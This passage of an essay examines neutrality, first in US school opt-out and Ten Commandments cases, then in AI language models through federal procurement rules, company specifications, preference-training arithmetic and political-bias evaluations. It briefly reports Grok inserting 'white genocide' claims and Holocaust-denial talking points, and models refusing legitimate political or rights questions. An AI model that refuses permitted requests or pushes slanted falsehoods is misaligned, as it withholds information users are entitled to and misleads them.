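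Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that being exposed to an idea doesn't prohibit anyone from practising a religion. On her reading, Wisconsin had violated the rights of the Amish by compelling them to do something their faith forbade, not by exposing their children to worldly views. Montgomery County's rules said that teachers wouldn't ask any child to change how they felt about sexuality or gender. She also quoted more of the guidance than Alito had. In the example where the teacher was to call a pupil's remark hurtful, the remark began "That's weird". If a child said that being gay was against their religion, the suggested reply began "I understand that is what you believe".

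Alito and Sotomayor agreed that children's books often carry moral messages, and Alito seems right that these did. A story in which everyone rejoices at a wedding presents the wedding as good. But *Cinderella* does that too, and an English course in which every prince marries a princess also conveys a view of marriage. The five new books leaned one way and the existing books may well have leaned the other, so whether the school was taking sides depends on which books one counts.

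The board's claim to neutrality was weaker than Sotomayor's defence of it. Its guidance suggested telling worried parents that the lessons weren't meant to make pupils think a certain way, but to show that "there is no one 'right' or 'normal' way to be". This is similar to what Frost had complained about. A teacher who says that there is no right way to be is contradicting a child's belief about marriage, not just reporting the fact that some people don't share it.

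### The exposure argument changes sides

On December 30, 2025, F. Dennis Saylor, a federal judge in Massachusetts, applied the ruling in *Alan L. v. Lexington Public Schools*, a case about a Christian father who wanted his five-year-old son kept away from ten books. Saylor granted a preliminary injunction requiring the schools to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the boy wasn't "taught or otherwise exposed to" the books' content anywhere in school, according to Religion Clause's *Lower Court Applies Supreme Court's Classroom Religious Opt-Out Decision* (2025). In 2026, Fox News reported that Saylor had ruled for the schools on two books about gender stereotypes. Decision Magazine's *California Parents Win Gender Ideology Battle With School District* (2026) reports that a California district made a broader concession that year, agreeing to offer notice and opt-outs for lessons that conflict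 with parents' religious beliefs.

In Texas, defenders of religious displays argued that exposure is harmless. A 2025 state law requires every public school classroom to display a poster of the Ten Commandments in a King James translation. The Fifth Circuit upheld the law nine to eight in *Nathan v. Alamo Heights Independent School District* (2026). The majority reasoned that teachers would not catechize pupils or teach them to adopt the Commandments (quoted in Konnath, *5th Circ. OKs Ten Commandments In Texas Public Schools*, 2026). The legal scholar Stephanie Barclay had made a similar argument, calling the posters "mere exposure to religious content" in a piece excerpted in *Fifth Circuit en banc in Classroom Ten Commandment Case* (2026).

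Opponents of the posters now rely on *Mahmoud*. A commentary on the case, Canopy Forum's *Nathan v. Alamo Heights Independent School District* (2026), argues that the poster is a list of commands, about half of them plainly religious, for an audience legally required to attend. Luchenitser, Tai and Zalph (2026), lawyers at Americans United for Separation of Church and State, cited *Mahmoud* when they petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision.

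The Ten Commandments posters are harder to defend as exposure than the Holt readers were, because they show pupils one view instead of many, though no teacher has to discuss them or correct a child who disagrees. Anyone who thinks a storybook threatens a Catholic five-year-old's faith needs a reason to think that a permanently displayed order to have no other gods doesn't threaten a Hindu five-year-old's. People who object only to the posters have an easier answer, because the First Amendment forbids the government to establish a religion but not to promote tolerance. But that argument is about which views a school may promote, and it doesn't show that exposure is neutral.

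### Whether a right to opt out can stop

Sotomayor warned that the majority's test had no limit. Some parents have religious objections to patriotism, women's rights, interfaith marriage or eating meat, all of which schoolbooks sometimes favour. L. Joe Dunman, a law professor at the University of Louisville, likewise asks whether the ruling creates a "functionally unlimited right to veto school policies" in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor’s Unanswered Questions* (2026). He also asks what judges should do when a child's parents disagree, and whether children have any right to direct their own religious lives, but he offers no firm answers to any of these questions.

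If every lesson carries values, a right to opt out of any lesson whose values parents reject could extend to the whole timetable. Alito's test is narrower because it requires that a lesson seriously threaten a child's religious development. Saylor's ruling on the two books about gender stereotypes suggests that judges can use this test to deny opt-outs.

But the test requires predicting a lesson's effects, and reading the books and the guidance, as the majority did, is a risky way to do that. Arold found that fuller teaching of evolution changed Americans' beliefs about evolution without making them less religious, although someone who read a biology textbook as Frost did would expect it to weaken children's faith.

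Practical difficulties could also limit the right. Suppose, hypothetically, that a class has 900 lessons a year, five on each of 180 days, and ten families each object to 2 percent of them, or 18 lessons. If they all object to the same 18, the teacher can put those lessons into one unit and plan for ten absences. If each family objects to a different 18, a child will have to leave the room for 180 lessons, an average of one a day. The first case resembles the sex education unit that Montgomery County already handled. Sotomayor feared the second and predicted that many schools would avoid it by dropping any book likely to draw objections, which would also deprive other families' children of those books.

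The right is also limited to parents with religious objections. Many of the original opt-out requests in Montgomery County weren't religious. An atheist mother who thinks that fairy-tale weddings teach girls to depend on men has no claim under *Mahmoud*, even if the stories conflict with what she teaches at home. This limit keeps the number of opt-outs down, but it favors religious conceptions of the good over secular ones.

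None of these limits protects the child. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part in *Yoder*, thought the Court should have asked what the Amish teenagers wanted. Brighouse's example of gay teenagers who know no happy gay adults shows why this matters, since some of them will have parents who opted them out. Missing five storybooks won't close off a child's future, but a parent who could remove every mention of other ways of life would come close to the repression that Gutmann's principles forbid.

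Lively's distinction between civil and religious toleration suggests a better limit. A school could excuse a boy from *Prince & Knight*, but not from the rule against taunting a classmate who has two mothers. Both sets of parents could probably accept this limit. Boggs noted that the Hawkins County families did not object to civil toleration, and the Montgomery County parents said they taught their children to treat everyone with respect. The limit would still be hard to apply in a kindergarten. If the boy asks why his classmate has two mothers, the simplest truthful answer may be that they love each other and got married, which is almost exactly what the mother says in *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*.

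## How values enter AI systems and the claim that they need not

A child can also ask a chatbot why her classmate has two mothers. The answer will come from a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of other people's writing. Because no teacher picks the words, the answer can seem free of anyone's values. Some philosophers hold that no tool has values apart from its users' purposes. Since 2025, the US government has made the more modest claim that a language model can lean towards an ideology, but its developers can and should build one that doesn't.

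### Tools and their users

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the general view in a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He was answering the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had asked in 1980 whether artifacts have politics. Winner's best-known example was a set of low overpasses on Long Island, New York. Winner reported that the planner Robert Moses wanted them low so that buses, and therefore many poor and Black New Yorkers, couldn't get to the beach. On Winner's account, the overpasses still kept people out long after Moses was gone.

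Pitt replied that only people have values. Anyone who inspects an overpass or its blueprints will find heights and lengths but nothing that looks like a value. If the overpass did contain values, it would be hard to say whose they were, since Moses, his engineers and the politicians who paid for it may all have wanted different things. Pitt accepts that people's values influence what they build, but denies that those values become part of it.

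Historians have since doubted the story about Moses, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway. But a nine-foot overpass will stop a twelve-foot bus regardless of what the driver values or what Moses intended. Winner can therefore be right that a design may favour some people before anyone uses it, even if Pitt is right that values belong only to people.

Pitt's view partly fits language models. The same model can write a speech for a vegetarian campaign and an advertisement for a steakhouse, and the campaigner and the restaurant owner supply the aims. But unlike a hammer, a model can also respond when a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. The user hasn't supplied an answer, and whether she gets a yes, a no or a list of arguments depends largely on what the developers did beforehand. Even if a model has no values in Pitt's sense, its answers may lean one way, and its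 developers may be responsible for that.

### The American rules on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

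One of Trump's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Few people would defend those changes as historically accurate, and the truth-seeking condition alone would rule them out.

The neutrality condition is harder to interpret. The word "intentionally" makes it resemble neutrality of justification, since a slant picked up by accident from training text wouldn't violate that part of the rule. The exception for judgments that users can find out about is a requirement of openness, not neutrality. Trump also directed that vendors be allowed to meet the condition by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or test results, so a company could apparently sell an agency a model with a declared ideology, though such a model would hardly be a neutral, nonpartisan tool.

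The order also names only one side's ideas as dogma. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Suppose an analyst at the Department of Labor asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring. Truth-seeking requires the model to describe the evidence, whichever way it points, but a developer might reasonably worry that an answer using the concept would look ideological. A defender could say that Trump named the slant that had actually turned up in products, and that "such as" leaves room for others. That explains his choice of example, but the definition still isn't even-handed because it names no conservative idea.

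When the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) restated the principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), it dropped the reference to DEI and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask about training, standing instructions, filters and tests for bias. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

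Merve Hickok, who works on AI policy, doubts that this will achieve much. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that vendors may test their own models and that agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her organisation and others had told OMB that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was "neither objective nor neutral", citing examples including claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust denial. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok. If officials enforced neutrality only against slants they disliked, the rule would favour their own side, but one product is weak evidence that they do this.

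By late 2026 OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, were using different wording. GSA had proposed a clause based on the OMB principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports a contractor coalition's objection that companies selling other developers' models can't "guarantee model neutrality". The final clause, which took effect on October 19 according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), mostly leaves out neutrality. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any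 time, so its testers will have to decide what counts as ideological.

The Pentagon kept the original wording. On October 20 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told military buyers that they must comply with the White House directives and sent them templates for documenting and enforcing the principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### What the companies aim for

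The leading developers also publish what they want from their models. None aims for a model without values, and they don't all want the same sort of neutrality.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, in 2024. The defaults included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The two are difficult to combine, since an objective answer may change the mind of a user who thinks the earth is flat. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a later version's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

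OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Objectivity is one of the defaults, so a user can ask for a one-sided essay. OpenAI also aims for ChatGPT to have no political bias "in any direction". The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that the company never defined bias. OpenAI tested for narrower faults, such as covering only one side of a contested subject or presenting political opinions as the model's own.

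In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Most users will welcome that, but a believer who thinks people should defer to religious authority could fairly call it a view about how to live, for much the same reason she might object to Brighouse's lessons in comparing ways of life.

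Anthropic, the maker of Claude, relies more on judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer opinions. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so. This distinction resembles Hand's test for which questions a teacher should leave open, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide which questions those are.

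When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects, and blamed the text available on the internet. It wanted to remove bias and have Llama explain both sides of a contentious issue. xAI has said its goal for Grok is to seek the truth, even when it is unpopular. Those aims can conflict. A model that gave equal support to both sides on whether childhood vaccines cause autism would mislead people, and a developer who is sure of the truth about whether eating meat is wrong may build a model that preaches. A company can also state an aim without achieving it. Hickok reports that xAI acknowledged political bias in its published summary for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail about reducing it, and didn't mention bias at all in the summary for Grok 4.1.

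### Choices from training text to filter

Whatever a company aims for, its staff have to make decisions at each stage of building a model. One question, whether it is wrong to eat meat, shows where value judgments can enter.

A model first learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, across a vast collection of books, websites and computer code. Someone has to decide what to include, what to leave out and how often to repeat the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 in every 100 adults eat meat, but 70 in every 100 web pages on the ethics of meat argue against eating it, because people who see nothing wrong with it seldom write about it. If the developer takes the pages as they come, the model will learn mostly from opponents of eating meat. If the developer adjusts the mixture to match the population, they have decided that views deserve space in proportion to the number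 of people who live by them. Hickok argues that models amplify the views most common in their data. Later training can counteract this, but only through further choices.

Next, people write example answers for the model to imitate. A writer who gets the meat question must decide whether a good answer reaches a verdict, whether it starts with animal suffering or with nutrition, and whether it mentions religion. Even if the examples leave the question out, the model may handle it the way it learned to handle euthanasia or taxes.

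Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The developer has to choose the raters and tell them what to look for. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note that biased raters or data can bias a model, often unintentionally. Some developers have another AI model do part of the rating by following written principles, which shifts much of the decision about which answers are better to whoever writes the principles.

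Companies also write rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, for their models. A rule that calls for balance on contested questions needs a list of those questions or a test for identifying them, and people who have given up meat for moral reasons may not think the morality of eating meat should count as contested. If a company writes no rule, it leaves the decision to individual raters, who may each apply a different rule.

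An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on a model, can add standing instructions that users don't usually see. A recipe service could instruct the model to suggest vegetarian dishes first. Without that instruction, users get whatever the developer's training produced. A few lines of instructions can change a model's replies considerably. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X, and xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation.

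Finally, a filter can block certain questions or answers, and somebody has to decide how strict it should be. A strict filter against violent material might block an accurate description of a slaughterhouse, and with it some of the evidence for vegetarianism, whereas a loose one would let through gore that few users want. Fisher and colleagues observe that existing detection systems have trouble scoring political bias and determining how much of it should trigger a refusal.

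A developer could leave out the raters, rules and filters, but the model would still give some answer about meat, and the developer would have chosen to release it that way. In this sense the choices are unavoidable. That doesn't mean every choice has a political effect worth worrying about. OMB suggests that truthfulness will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A developer who deletes duplicate web pages to save money has a neutral reason, even if this slightly changes what the model writes about meat.

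### How preference training can magnify a majority

The arithmetic of preference training can turn a modest preference among raters into a very strong tendency in a model. Suppose raters see two answers to the meat question. Answer A defends eating meat, answer B argues against it, and 60 percent of raters prefer A.

The developer first turns these votes into scores, called rewards. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards, the model assumes that:

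Probability that a rater prefers A = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. Dividing the probability of preferring A by the probability of preferring B gives the odds, and these depend only on the difference between the rewards. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

The symbol ln means the natural logarithm, which undoes the exponential. A's reward is therefore higher by about 0.41. The individual rewards have no meaning by themselves, since adding 10 to both would leave the difference between them unchanged.

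The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward. Training for reward alone would push it to give A every time, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty depends on a weight, usually written β, and on how far the probabilities have moved, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A small β lets the model move a long way.

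If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and *p* is the new probability of A, the developer wants the value of *p* that maximises:

0.405*p* − β[*p* ln(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.5)]

The first term is the reward gained by giving A more often, leaving out a constant, and the second is the penalty. At the best value of *p*, a slight increase would add as much penalty as reward. This happens when 0.405 = β ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With β = 0.1:

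Odds of A = e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58

The raters split 60 to 40, but the trained model favours A by about 58 to 1, giving it roughly 98 percent of the time. With β = 1, the model would reproduce the 60 to 40 split, and with β = 0.5 it would give A about 69 percent of the time. So an engineer who picks the penalty weight also influences how often the less popular answer appears, perhaps without considering the question about meat.

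The result also depends on the starting model and the size of the majority. If the starting model had favoured B by 4 to 1, the same training would leave A ahead by about 14 to 1. If only 50.5 percent of raters had preferred A, the trained model would give A about 55 percent of the time.

This calculation is idealised. A real model can produce countless answers to a question, and the developer has to estimate rewards for most of them from ratings of other answers. Training may stop well before it reaches the best value of *p*. The calculation also treats the raters as one population with a single set of rewards, but 60 percent approval could come from mild preferences spread across everyone or from two groups that disagree completely. Raters may also have preferred A because it was shorter or clearer, so training might reward brevity or clarity rather than a view about meat.

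Preference training doesn't have to make a model partisan, either. If answer A had set out both sides fairly and answer B had preached, then by the same arithmetic the model would have been balanced about 98 percent of the time. The method magnifies whatever the raters tend to prefer, including even-handedness. But Fisher and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, so developers can't count on raters to favour balance unless they ask them to.

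### Whether political neutrality is impossible

The choices and the arithmetic show how a model can develop a political leaning, but Fisher and colleagues go further. They argue that no AI system can fully achieve political neutrality, which they define as "not favoring some political viewpoints over others." Their case combines philosophical premises with practical difficulties, and some parts are much better than others.

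They first argue that nobody can discuss a political topic without taking some kind of position, and that even holding neutrality as an ideal means affirming values such as tolerance and civility. The last point is true, but it is close to Budziszewski's objection to neutral schools and has the same limit. A developer can value civility and still build a model that describes two tax plans accurately and recommends neither. If valuing fairness were enough to make someone partial, nobody could be impartial about anything, and the argument would apply no more to AI than to anything else.

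The narrower premise that the model has to describe some tax plans and leave others out is more convincing. Including the two largest parties' plans but omitting a libertarian proposal to abolish income tax treats that proposal as less worth hearing, yet an answer that included every plan would be too long to read. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with models that present all "reasonable" viewpoints, since people disagree about which ones are reasonable.

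Another premise is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. This is right, and it is a good objection to trying to make a model neutral by making it centrist. Suppose one party would allow abortion up to 24 weeks of pregnancy and another would ban it entirely. A model that recommended a limit of 12 weeks would disagree with both. The midpoint also depends on who is counted. If a third group that would allow abortion up to 40 weeks were included, the midpoint between the extremes would move from 12 weeks to 20.

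But a model can be impartial without recommending the midpoint. It can explain the case for a ban, a 12-week limit and a 24-week limit, and leave the choice to the user. The premise therefore rules out centrism as a definition of neutrality, but not most other definitions.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. In some cases it clearly does. If a tenant asks whether a landlord may evict her without notice and the model declines to discuss housing law, the refusal probably helps the landlord, who is more likely to have a lawyer. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn about refusals that keep members of a minority group from learning their rights.

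Silence about which candidate to vote for is different. Suppose one candidate leads by 55 to 45 and a model declines to recommend either. The leader is better off than if the model had campaigned for her opponent, but no better off than if the model had never existed. Whether silence counts as help depends on the starting point for the comparison, as it did with the school leaving age. The premise that failing to help the weaker side counts as helping the stronger one is too broad as a general rule, because it implies that a dentist who doesn't talk politics with patients is supporting the government. It does apply when a model withholds information that people need and can't easily get elsewhere, or is silent about only one side's arguments.

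Fisher and colleagues' last philosophical premise is that nobody can determine whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't establish that neutrality is impossible. A coin may be perfectly fair even though no finite number of tosses can prove it. People also make reasonable judgments about intentions and effects without certainty, as when judges infer motives from documents and doctors estimate the effects of drugs from trials.

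The premise also leaves out neutrality of treatment, which depends on neither motives nor results. A tester can test for it by asking a model for a speech supporting each of two parties and comparing the speeches. Deciding whether the speeches are equally good still takes some judgment, and similar treatment in a hundred tests doesn't guarantee similar treatment in the next conversation.

The practical part of the argument is more persuasive. Training text and raters are biased in ways that developers can't entirely remove, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model could be neutral on average and still be biased in a particular answer. For example, if a model argued for one side in half its replies and for the other side in the rest, it would look balanced overall, but every user would get a one-sided answer. These are good reasons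 to doubt that any current model is perfectly neutral, but they don't show that a better model couldn't come closer. Fisher and colleagues themselves call removing bias an unsolved research problem.

They also ask whether complete neutrality would be desirable. Their most serious reason for doubt is that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. If one side's favourite claim about election fraud is false, a model that presents it as equally credible will mislead people. The two conditions in Trump's order could therefore conflict. A developer who puts truth first will sometimes produce answers that please one party more than the other, and the other party may call those answers biased even when they are correct.

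Fisher and colleagues borrow Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree and recommend that developers still try to approximate it. Their recommendation is easier to defend than the title of their paper might suggest. A model that urges every undecided voter to support the same candidate is plainly less neutral than one that describes both candidates accurately, and we can know this without being able to describe a perfectly neutral model.

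## Approximating and measuring neutrality in AI systems

A developer who accepts that neutrality comes in degrees still has to decide how a more neutral model should respond to political questions. Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques, which they call approximations because each achieves only part of what people want from neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to everything one system produces, and one to all the AI systems in use.

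Each technique has a short formal definition, in which *M* is a model, *x* is a question and *M*(*x*) is the model's answer. Fisher and colleagues also rate the techniques on utility (whether people get useful information), safety, clarity, fairness between viewpoints, and user agency (people's control over what they can find out).

### One voter's question, answered four ways

Suppose a state is about to vote on school vouchers, and a mother there asks a model whether the state should help pay for private schooling.

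A refusal has no content, which Fisher and colleagues write as *M*(*x*) = ∅. She reads only that the model doesn't discuss political questions. She can't misread this, and it doesn't push her towards either side, but she learns nothing about vouchers, not even what one is. Refusals can also add up to a bias. A model that writes speeches against vouchers but refuses to write speeches for them favours one side, though nobody could tell this from a single refusal.

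Under avoidance, the model says something related without answering the question. Formally, dist(*M*(*x*), *y*) > *k*, so the distance in meaning between the model's answer, *M*(*x*), and a direct answer, *y*, must exceed some threshold *k*. The mother might learn that vouchers let parents spend public money on private school fees, without the model recommending anything. A bare fact can still favor one side. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of the budget should go to schools. If the model replies that the current share is 30 percent, some people will take this as an endorsement of 30 percent. The formal definition also allows irrelevant answers, since a soup recipe is far in meaning from any answer about vouchers. A useful version would need a maximum distance as well as a minimum.

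Under reasonable pluralism, the model presents every reasonable viewpoint: *M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ}, where *m* is the number of such viewpoints. It might tell the mother that supporters want poorer families to have choices that richer ones already have, that some opponents worry about public school budgets, and that others object to paying for religious teaching. This gives her more to think about than refusal or avoidance would, much as Stenhouse's neutral chairman gave a class more to think about by bringing in another document. But the answer is longer, somebody has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and the model could present a false claim about test scores as respectfully as a true one.

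Under output transparency, the model can take a side but has to describe its bias: *M*(*x*) = {*yᵢ*, *b*(*i*)}, where *yᵢ* is an answer with bias *i* and *b*(*i*) describes that bias. She might get a direct answer in favour of vouchers, with a note that this conclusion gives more weight to parents' choices than to the benefits of educating children together. The note has to be accurate, and even an accurate note doesn't make the answer neutral. A model could analyse its own answers for bias, but Fisher and colleagues warn that this might amplify the bias.

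The arguments on both sides are probably the most useful of these answers for a voter with a week to decide. If she has already read them and wants to test her conclusion against someone else's, the labelled opinion may be more useful.

### From single answers to whole systems

The mother can't tell from her own conversation whether her neighbour got a different answer. Uniform neutrality requires the model to give them similar answers: *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), where *K* and *L* are two sets of background information about the user or the topic. A model should be as helpful about registering to vote in a conservative state as in a liberal one, and it should answer questions about Donald Trump and Barack Obama with similar sentiment. This guarantees consistency but not balance, since a model that urged every user to vote for vouchers would still meet the requirement.

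Reflective neutrality gives each user with bias *j* a model, *Mⱼ*, with the same bias. The name comes from therapy, where a therapist may stay neutral by repeating a patient's thought back to them. If the mother distrusts public schools, she hears the case for vouchers, while her neighbour, who teaches at one, hears the case against. The developer hasn't imposed one outlook on both of them, but each hears less of the other side. It seems generous to call this neutrality, since few people would call a politician neutral for promising tax cuts to one audience and more spending to another.

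OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes a limited kind of personalisation, in which users can adjust ChatGPT's tone or give it lasting instructions, and says that these controls "don't change the facts". This is less than reflective neutrality, provided that tone and content stay separate. They may not always stay separate in politics, where a more direct answer can also leave out qualifications.

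System transparency requires a developer to release a model *Mᵢ* with a description of its bias, *B*(*i*). Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", which could show the model's political leanings on economic and social questions, where its training data came from and who rated its answers, with separate versions for different countries. Trump's order on AI purchasing allows similar disclosures from vendors.

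It is less clear who should design the label. A government could make companies provide the information, but a ruling party might require the label to report how strongly the model supports its leader. Independent organisations would be harder for a party to control, though they usually depend on companies to cooperate.

Neutrality through diversity applies to the whole market of models. Each model can have a slant as long as the slants differ enough, which Fisher and colleagues express as Var({*M*₁(*x*), …, *Mₙ*(*x*)}) > *k*, where Var measures how widely the models' answers vary. The idea comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that good ideas prevail through competition. It resembles Ebels-Duggan's proposal for schools with different worldviews. Fisher and colleagues thought that no such market existed yet in 2025, because most models leaned liberal.

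The formula needs some repair if Var is ordinary statistical variance. Suppose we score each model's slant from −10 for far left to 10 for far right. Three models with scores of 2, 6 and 10 all lean right and have a variance of about 10.7. Three models with scores of −3, 0 and 3 balance one another but have a variance of 6, so the formula counts the one-sided market as more neutral. It also ignores how many people use each model, even though a right-wing model with a thousand users does little to balance a left-wing model with a billion.

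None of the eight techniques does well on all five ratings. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user agency. Every technique rated well for safety is rated badly for user agency, and vice versa, a pattern Fisher and colleagues don't remark on. A developer choosing among the techniques is therefore largely deciding whether to protect people from slanted answers or let them seek such answers out, and people who disagree about paternalism will disagree about this choice.

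### A snapshot from 2025

Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing among the techniques for single answers, based on whether the user wants facts or an opinion, whether she has demanded a particular viewpoint, and whether people commonly debate the matter. A question about gun control calls for several viewpoints, while "Should we have slavery?" calls for a direct answer because there is little or no debate about it. Hand would agree about slavery, but for a different reason. On his test, the arguments settle the question no matter how many people dispute it.

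Fisher and colleagues then tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 44 questions from official American voting websites, 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 30 harmful political questions, 150 political opinion questions and 17 conspiracy theories, many of them worded in several ways. GPT-4o labelled the technique in each answer. Two people checked a sample of 15 answers from each set, with 75 percent agreement.

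GPT-4o came closest to what the researchers wanted. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3 percent of the political opinion questions and refused all the harmful ones. R1 took a side on 20.8 percent of the opinion questions and Llama on 8.1 percent, and neither model labelled its bias. R1 failed to refuse 83 percent of the harmful questions, and Llama 30 percent.

Newer models have replaced all four, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The human rights results show a more lasting problem. The researchers wanted direct answers to these questions, but Claude offered several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of them and avoided another 16.7 percent, so it lost marks for being too balanced. Someone who regards the Universal Declaration as one political outlook among many would have scored those answers higher, and Fisher and colleagues describe their choice of desired answers as subjective.

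### OpenAI's test with charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian issues and the economy. The charged liberal version mentions "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins by saying that the country is being invaded.

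OpenAI lets a model match the user's tone but wants the model's facts, reasoning and coverage to stay neutral whichever version of a question it gets. This standard is close to uniform neutrality. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining to answer when there is no good reason to.

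OpenAI found little bias in its models' answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount in their answers to charged ones. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. A model can therefore appear balanced on neutral questions but still treat charged liberal and conservative questions differently.

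Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Either OpenAI couldn't write perfectly objective answers or the grader is too strict. In both cases, a score of 0.1 means little on its own, but comparing scores can still help show whether one model is more objective than another.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, for example, up to 1 percent of the political ones could be biased. The test also excludes web search, where the choice of sources could add further bias.

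### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of six models using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair address the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For example, one might be for an essay arguing for the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay arguing for the Republicans'. Other pairs involve stories, jokes or reviews of the evidence.

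Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each pair for even-handedness. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it would get a low score. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal.

The grader also recorded how often the models refused a request and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent, and Grok 4 almost never did. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. A higher rate of acknowledgment isn't obviously better, because a student who wants a balanced briefing will want opposing views included, but a speechwriter won't.

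The comparison wasn't entirely equal. Anthropic ran the Claude models with the standing instructions from its app, which include guidance on being even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might have done better with OpenAI's instructions, although Gemini ranked first without Google's.

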